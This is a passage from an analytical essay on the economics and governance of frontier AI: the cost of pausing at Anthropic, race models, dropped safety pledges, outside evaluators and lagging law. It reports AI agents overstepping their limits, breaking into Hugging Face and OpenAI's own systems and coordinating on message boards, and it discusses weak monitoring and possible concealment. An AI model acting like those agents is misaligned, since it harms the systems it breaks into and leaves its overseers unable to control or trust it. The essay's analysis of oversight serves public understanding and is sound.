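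Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026, much of it on data centres and their chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, thinks a trillion dollars is likely for 2027. The four companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, has fallen by 70% in a year, and only Microsoft's was still positive that quarter.

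These companies build for many purposes, but long-horizon agents are a large part of what investors hope to profit from. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published *2026*, an essay that defines artificial general intelligence as "the ability to figure things out" and argues that long-horizon agents already have it, for practical purposes. In its main example, a founder asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent searches conference talks, checks which speakers have a real following, notices that one of them has probably grown restless in her job, and drafts her an email. The whole task takes 31 minutes.

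Sequoia argues that start-ups can now sell finished work instead of a tool, because agents can do the work itself, not just talk as earlier AI products did. It estimated that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes and, assuming METR's trend of a doubling every seven months, would manage a full day by 2028 and a year by 2034. Getting from half an hour to a working day takes four doublings, so at the faster rate of one every 3.6 months, agents would get there by about spring 2027. But METR's trend is for tasks that agents complete half the time, and Sequoia applied it to reliable work.

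Sequoia admits that agents still lose track and sometimes charge confidently down the wrong path, though it thinks these failures are increasingly fixable. If it is right, the investment could pay off handsomely. The case does give companies a reason to dislike supervision, though. A founder who had to check every step of the search would save much less time, so the agent would be worth less to her. (The woman it found had no say in whether software should infer her mood from how often she posts.)

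### Money already spent and money still owed

Stopping can be expensive for a company even if it ignores the money it has already spent. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data centre and then learns that its next model may be dangerous. The $10 billion is a sunk cost, which means it is gone whether or not the company trains the model, so it is no reason to go ahead. People often make the mistake of continuing because of sunk costs, but a company that avoids this mistake can still find it expensive to stop.

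A capital commitment is spending that a company is already bound to make, such as a multi-year contract for computing capacity. This looks like a sunk cost too, because the company owes the money whatever it decides. The difference shows up when you work out what a pause would cost:

cost of a pause = income lost − spending avoided

A company that pauses loses income. If it can cancel its contracts, the savings partly make up for the loss, but otherwise it still has to pay for them. A company that has already spent $10 billion and owes nothing more can survive a bad year, while one that still owes $10 billion may go bankrupt, and someone else would then decide what happens to its models.

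Commitments on this scale are now common. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, covering computing capacity, stock and energy, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Fitzgerald's figures don't show how much of this Alphabet could negotiate its way out of. But its suppliers have planned around the money, so a cut would affect far more than Alphabet.

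### What a six-month pause would cost Anthropic

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The company rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December, the rent is about $3.1 billion a month, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Six months at that rate would be $18.6 billion, more than Anthropic's entire revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

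The cost of a pause depends heavily on the contracts' cancellation terms. The widely reported total of $120.5 billion through 2029 is a maximum, because either side can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice on the first possible day, the contracts would end around late April and late June. For a six-month pause starting in early December 2026, it would then owe between $15.5 billion and $18.6 billion, depending on how the rent is divided between the contracts. By the summer of 2027, it could leave by paying about three months' rent, or $9.3 billion.

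Most of Anthropic's other contracts are harder to leave. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story on a draft of the prospectus from September, reports that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of its planned $518 billion in spending, or would have to pay it regardless of use. If Anthropic buys less from Google than it promised, it must pay the difference. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that published totals vary because journalists count different things, and some totals include spending that may not happen. The dates are more useful than the total for a decision about pausing. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts the commitments at over $70 billion in the next 12 months and over $450 billion by 2030, with another $450 billion due by 2045.

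Still, these bills wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic in six months. BOL News' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by October, so the SpaceXAI rent would take a little under half of six months' revenue at that rate. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the November listing raised tens of billions more.

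A pause in training also wouldn't waste all the computing power Anthropic rents. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of the year went to training, research and its own use of Claude. On that split, about $12.3 billion of the six-month SpaceXAI bill would be for this work. Some of it, including safety research, could continue during a pause. Anthropic can also switch chips from research to serving customers, and it told investors that customers already want more than it can supply. If it sold half of the $12.3 billion worth of capacity, at most about $6 billion would be wasted.

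The larger risk is to revenue, because customers pay for models that compare well with the competition. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter after users disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. This is weak evidence, since revenue still rose 47% in three months and some people blame the slowdown on the summer. But a long pause could reduce revenue if rivals kept releasing better models.

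As a rough illustration with invented rates, suppose Anthropic's revenue starts at $81 billion a year and would grow by 5% a month without a pause but shrink by 5% a month with one. Over six months, the pause would reduce revenue by about $14 billion, more than twice the $6 billion of wasted capacity. By the end, Anthropic would be earning at a rate of about $60 billion a year instead of $109 billion. It could use the idle chips again as soon as training resumed, but many of its customers would have moved to a rival.

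Anthropic would struggle to absorb that shortfall because of its five largest computing contracts, which Tom's Hardware estimates would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. The company can pay that if it keeps growing, but $60 billion a year wouldn't be enough. It orders much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so managers who sign a contract today make a later pause more expensive, perhaps before anybody knows what the models available then can do.

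If every rival also paused, customers would have no better model to switch to, and the developer would keep most of the revenue it would lose by pausing alone. The contracts would be a burden whether or not rivals paused. So a large part of the cost of stopping comes from competition.

### A model of the race

The best-known formal account of such competition is a short paper from Oxford. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The model has three main ingredients:

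- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
- Safety effort, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
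- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two equally matched teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows how capable anybody is. If one team cuts its safety effort by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing to a safe rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. Neither team wants to change its safety effort once the gain and the loss are equal:

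se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

With two teams, s is 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both teams would be better off if they both took more care, but a team that took more care alone would be more likely to lose.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for other cases, all with µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
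|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

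Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities also raises the risk, compared with complete ignorance. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, and a team that learns it is weak may take greater risks. Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk in every case.

### What happens when companies can respond to each other

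The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety effort once, so they can't react when a rival slows down, but real companies watch each other for years. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that decide at every moment whether to continue or stop for good. Each company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves, and a disaster would end both companies' profits.

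Suppose another month of development would raise a company's future profits by 3%. If it also adds a 1% chance of disaster, the company keeps developing whatever its rival does. If it adds a 4% chance, the company would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. Both eventually stop if each can see immediately when the other has stopped. If they find out slowly, neither may ever stop, because the first to stop could fall far behind before its rival follows. A company that thinks its rival will never stop also has little reason to stop itself.

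A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), found that restraint is harder if companies can hide their latest models for a while, since a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices. This seems to contradict the 2013 result because the two papers consider different uses of information. Knowing that a rival is close tempts a company to hurry, while being able to see that the rival has slowed down makes it safer for the company to slow down too. The second use seems more relevant to companies that release new models every few months. Even so, Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper found that faster detection can backfire, because each company waits to see the other stop first.

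Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two reasons AI companies rush: they compete for customers, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In his example with three companies, the industry as a whole would accept another month's delay if it reduced the accumulated risk by at least 0.25%, which is roughly the value lost by waiting. A single company counts only a third of the danger from its own speed, so it would require a reduction of at least 0.75%. The fear of losing the commercial prize adds another 7.5 percentage points to that threshold. The company therefore refuses delays that would be well worth it for all three together.

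Gan chose the strength of the commercial contest so that the model would produce a race in which companies spend half their computing power on research, so the 7.5 points aren't a measurement. He finds that, under his other assumptions, impatience and shared danger can't explain such a race by themselves. The commercial contest accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing if development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, but 44% if that chance is 25%.

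All these models describe how a calculating company would behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Volunteers in pairs chose repeatedly between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more but carried a risk of a large loss for the winner. People chose the unsafe option more often just after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to take more risks. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference.

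This is suggestive, but Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern only after their preregistered predictions failed, and the effect of being behind was statistically fragile. The volunteers were also playing a short game, with no engineers to object and no regulators to consider.

A different objection is that racing may be a mistake even for a selfish company or country. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favour racing underestimate its dangers, overestimate the prize and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. That could well be true, but a company can act on a mistaken belief about the prize for a long time, particularly when investors share it.

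### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026 and now publishes safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

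The company's explanation resembles the reasoning in papers on race models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it didn't make sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the new policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, if careful developers pause, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That same week, the Pentagon was threatening to cancel Anthropic's contract unless it allowed unrestricted military use of its models, though these accounts don't show that the threat caused the change. A company that simply found its promise inconvenient would probably also have blamed its competitors, so the explanation is only moderate evidence that competition was the real reason.

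According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to tie itself to the mast. The image is awkward for the company because Ulysses had his crew tie him up knowing he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A promise to pause is likewise most useful when pausing has become expensive, which is also when a company will most want to drop it.

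Kaplan also said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", which is nearly true in one example of the two-team race. Suppose one team publicly commits to complete safety, s = 1, and the other keeps its safety effort at 1/2. The careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, but the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%.

But the other team now faces a much slower rival, so it can take more precautions and still probably win. Its best choice is to raise s from 1/2 to √(2/3), or about 0.82. It then wins two times in three, and the chance of disaster drops to about 12%. The careful team also benefits, because its chance of building a safe AI rises from 25% to 33%.

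This result depends on having a single rival who believes the promise. In Gan's model, a lone rival also slows down when the other company does. With three equal companies, the other two respond to a small slowdown by slowing only if the commercial prize is worth more than three times what each company would have anyway. With four companies, the prize must be worth more than eight times that amount, or the rivals speed up. Anthropic has several strong competitors, so its restraint would probably help less than the two-team case suggests. To claim that its restraint wouldn't help anyone, the company would still have to show that its rivals wouldn't respond.

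### The argument over staying at the frontier

By October, Anthropic was telling investors much the same thing about its rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making clear that the company won't slow down on its own, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to do so. Mowshowitz also reports that the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, sell its models and own some of its shares while developing competing models, which gives the company another reason to worry about falling behind.

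A company that warns of AI's dangers while planning to use AI to build better AI can be accused of adding to them. Amodei's defence, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), starts by claiming that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Several companies can now build powerful AI, so he thinks the care with which each one trains, tests and, if necessary, holds back its models matters greatly. The February policy adds that a company that drops out can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

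The race model doesn't support this defence as it stands. When teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75% if one of five teams drops out. But all the teams in the model are equally careful, and Anthropic argues that it is more careful than the others.

Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of winning, with a 10% risk of disaster if it does, while any other winner would bring a 30% risk. The overall risk is then 25%. If Anthropic left and nothing else changed, the risk would rise to 30%. But if its departure let the others slow down enough to cut their risk to 24%, the world would be slightly safer without it. As these made-up numbers illustrate, Anthropic's defenders need to show both that it is substantially more careful than its rivals and that it doesn't push them to go much faster, while its critics need only cast doubt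 on one of these claims.

The dropped promise is relevant to the first point because it was one of the clearest ways Anthropic had said it would behave differently. Its commercial success is relevant to the second, because a company with $81 billion of annual revenue and one of the strongest models on the market is probably making other companies hurry, whatever its intentions.

The people deciding this also have a lot of money at stake. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If a pause cut the share price by a tenth, they would lose about $15 billion between them. That is a good reason to want people who don't own shares to examine their argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

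### Pressures in the other direction

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced the decision in his essay. This is hard to explain with a simple theory that investors and rivals make restraint impossible.

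Ordinary shareholders have little power over Anthropic, which makes it easier for the company to pause. Those who dislike a pause can sell their shares, but they can't vote it down. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial interest in the business can generally appoint a majority of the board, and the law requires the company to balance profit against the public benefit.

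A pause in general release also costs Anthropic much less than a pause in training, because it can keep selling the models it has already released and continue its research. The cost will grow if rivals release better models. How long Anthropic maintains the pause under that pressure will be better evidence of its restraint than the announcement was.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, citing the work needed on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Later in September, he said that going public at a time of such change could put pressure on the company to favour investors' expectations over safety (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*). The delay shows that a company can turn down one source of money. But OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the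 time, and Altman said that it intended to continue with AI progress. His reason for waiting also supports the view that investors' expectations can work against safety.

Some investors want companies to spend less. In Bank of America's November survey of 169 fund managers, a record net 38% said companies were investing too much (the share who said too much minus the share who said too little), and 52% expected at least one of the big data-centre builders to announce a cut within six months. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports that the bank's strategist took this as a message that companies should pause their AI spending. Analysts at Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were more optimistic, and days later investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had first asked.

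The fund managers worried about whether the spending would pay off, not about agents harming anyone. Their caution could still slow AI down. Anthropic has warned that its suppliers depend on borrowed money to build data centres, so tighter credit could delay the capacity it has ordered. But such a slowdown would end as soon as profits looked better, whether or not the models had become safer. Meanwhile, a company short of money might even cut its safety research first, since customers don't pay for that directly.

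Businesses may pay for safety indirectly. Amodei has argued that they want models they can control and understand, so safety helps Anthropic sell, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). This is plausible, since a bank won't keep paying for an agent that deletes its files. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 1,500 to 11,900 in the first nine months of 2026. But they may have come mainly because Claude writes good code, and the figure doesn't distinguish between the two reasons.

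The market also rewards only the kinds of safety that customers notice and care about. In the vending-machine contest, the best earner was also the worst at keeping agreements. The charity's director will change supplier if the agent loses her files, but she has less reason to pay extra for one that is careful with the medical notes, because donors like Mr Okafor would bear most of the harm from a leak.

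## Why public knowledge and law arrive after deployment

Mr Okafor can't protect himself by picking a more careful agent, because the charity picks it. People in his position usually rely on the law. But legislators need to know what agents do before they can write sensible rules, and by the time they find out, thousands of charities may have handed over their records. This delay between a technology's deployment and informed public rules for it is called governance lag.

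### Collingridge's dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what its effects will be. By the time the effects are obvious, people have built homes and careers around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. The commissioners could have shaped the car's future quite easily, but they didn't know what to ask for. The reasons to want fewer cars are now well known, but a government that wants to reduce their number may have to rebuild its suburbs.

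Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve this. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. Mistakes by long-horizon agents are often slow to show up, since a wrong merge can sit unnoticed in a finished database. Some are easy to correct once found. If a harness drops rules from its summaries, the software firm can quickly fix it for every customer. But nobody can quickly unwind hundreds of billions of dollars of computing contracts, or give graduates back the years in which firms hired no beginners.

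The European Union's AI Act gives a sense of the timescale. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Its most demanding duties cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and they include designing the system so that a person can oversee and stop it. The first of these duties were due on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported. If the 50% time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, those 16 months will multiply it by

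2^(16/3.6) ≈ 22

An agent that could do a week's work at the start would be able to do about five months' work at the end.

This illustrates how much the technology could change before a postponed rule takes effect. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the increase would be about fivefold, and nobody knows whether either rate will last. These figures don't measure risk, which also depends on what an agent can access. An agent with a very long horizon may be harmless if it can't reach anything important, while a much weaker one can do damage if somebody connects it to medical records. The postponed duties also apply only to listed uses, which leave out much of what agents do now, such as ordinary programming.

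### Who set the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

Collingridge assumed that nobody knows early on what a technology will do. Companies that build long-horizon agents often know a fair amount about what the agents will do, but outsiders learn what the companies let them see.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR reports that they agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, including what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigation was limited to these questions, so the researchers couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent a repeat, or examine how training had produced agents like these.

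OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told reporters that the break-in was probably more important for understanding how severe the incident was, according to The Indian Express.

During the first visit, which lasted two days, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much fuller set of 1,196. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had stopped at the first visit, the public would have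 received a less accurate account.

The investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of which METR says ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute during normal working hours would need more than 30 years to finish them. The team stayed until ten at night, but most of the reading was done by AI agents, which Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, described as "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. The investigators also couldn't query the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

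OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from removals that the report points out. So the narrow scope seems to have kept more from the public than the redactions did. OpenAI deserves some credit for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent.

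Alongside its praise, METR admits in a footnote that its investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who depend on future invitations have a reason to be polite. The Decoder reports that METR would like companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

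### What Anthropic took out of METR's findings

On 20 October, METR published its review of the section on misalignment in the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models. Misalignment is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would probably have been too reassured.

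Anthropic held back much more in November. It let METR study how far AI was speeding up its research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews, according to Mowshowitz. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year.

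METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe in general terms which conclusions depended on them, but readers can't check the reasoning. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

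Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

In the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues, teams that learn about each other's capabilities tend to take more risks. But the headline finding, that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before, is already enough to make a rival hurry. Secrecy can also add to the pressure. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find it harder to hold back if their rivals can hide their latest work. McCandlish's argument also implies that the more a discovery speeds up AI research, the stronger the case for keeping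 it from the public, so people would know least about the developments that matter most to them.

METR published a second review on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. By the time the review came out in November, Anthropic had finished training two newer internal models since July, judging by the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

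On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused a week later. White's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), repeats that the missing material is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (2026). He pointed out that the reasons for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

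Byrne has the stronger argument. A committee can leak, and few of its members could interpret a table of training metrics, but it could take advice from AISI, which already works with Anthropic on testing its models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, notes that inspectors see inside nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

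### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since agreed to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within a company for an extended period. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which are the most detailed and differ considerably from METR's terms at Anthropic.

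| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Material available | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves employees in advance, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anybody else |
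| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can't publish what it learns only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Anthropic's terms for METR are clearly better than those of the November study, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fixed the redaction categories in advance, and METR can object publicly if it thinks the company has cut too much. But these terms apply only to METR. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing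 the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report.

OpenAI's arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She thinks these conversations matter because employees tell investigators what they are missing. This was a problem in the summer, when OpenAI staff had seen agents use a message board weeks before the attack. OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluation yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

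Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI says METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Mother Jones concludes that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what investigators examine. That is fair as a definition, but a limited assessment by competent critics is still far better than none, and no law required OpenAI to allow it.

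Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect. Regulators choose the examiners and can order a bank to change, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, who can only write reports.

There are also very few of them. Business Standard reports that METR had about 35 employees when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having plenty of money. METR maintains the best-known measure of agents' abilities, helped investigate the summer's most serious incident and now has people inside two competing companies, so the public may well miss any problem that METR overlooks.

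### Laws, accords and bills

Bank examiners have little official guidance specific to agents. In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced the model-risk guidance that large banks had followed for fifteen years. According to *The Diligence Wall*, a newsletter article about AI in finance, the new version leaves out generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". This reasoning fits Collingridge's argument that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is new. Banks still have a general duty to manage risk, but the new guidance gives them no specific standard for an agent that moves money overnight.

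The main American measure for frontier developers is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The accord has already had some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cites it as a reason for giving the four evaluators access. But a company can leave a voluntary accord when it becomes inconvenient, and Anthropic's old promise to pause shows how that can happen.

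Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, aim to go further by creating independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models, according to The Indian Express. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, says he believes the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but can't know, because companies don't have to report such incidents. Federal law generally doesn't require them to, but California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in like this one might not qualify.

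Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the bill adapted the FRONTIER Act, tightening some parts and loosening others. Because it would also have overridden much of state law, he doubts it was better than passing nothing. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that it set a very high bar for the federal government to block a company's model. Amodei replied by pointing to steps the company had taken to its own disadvantage, including supporting SB 53. A company may sincerely want regulation and still draft a law that suits it, so legislators need advisers who don't work for the companies.

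In Britain, Byrne's committee has called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and listed ten gaps in current safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the gaps include no legal power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and inadequate protection for whistleblowers. AISI relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee wants a separate regulator that could demand independent checks of safety claims and pause high-risk training. It also wants ministers, rather than companies, to decide how much risk the country accepts.

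Singapore moved earlier. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, decide in advance which steps need human approval, test and monitor the agent, and train the people who use it. A charity director who followed it would probably have kept the volunteers' medical notes away from the office email. But the framework is voluntary, and it addresses the organisations that deploy agents more than the research inside frontier developers.

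### Political spending

AI companies have largely lobbied against regulation, though Anthropic and a few others have encouraged some of it. Disclosures to the US Congress show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Each reported roughly $3 million for 2025. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, reported about $24 million for 2024.

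These are small amounts for such companies. Three million dollars would cover less than two hours of the rent Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI for chips. The amounts also exclude election spending. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

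The industry's spending shows that it cares about the outcome, but not how much of the delay it caused. Legislatures are also slow on subjects where nobody lobbies. Both sides of the argument now have funding, though an AI company is paying on each side and nobody is lobbying for Mr Okafor.

### How late is the law?

Someone could object that this account exaggerates the lag, because some law has always applied to agents. Negligence and product liability apply to the harm they cause. British data protection law gives health information special protection and requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data before they begin. That law doesn't mention agents, but if the charity's job counted as high-risk, the director should have done an assessment before Monday, and a good one might have found the volunteers' notes.

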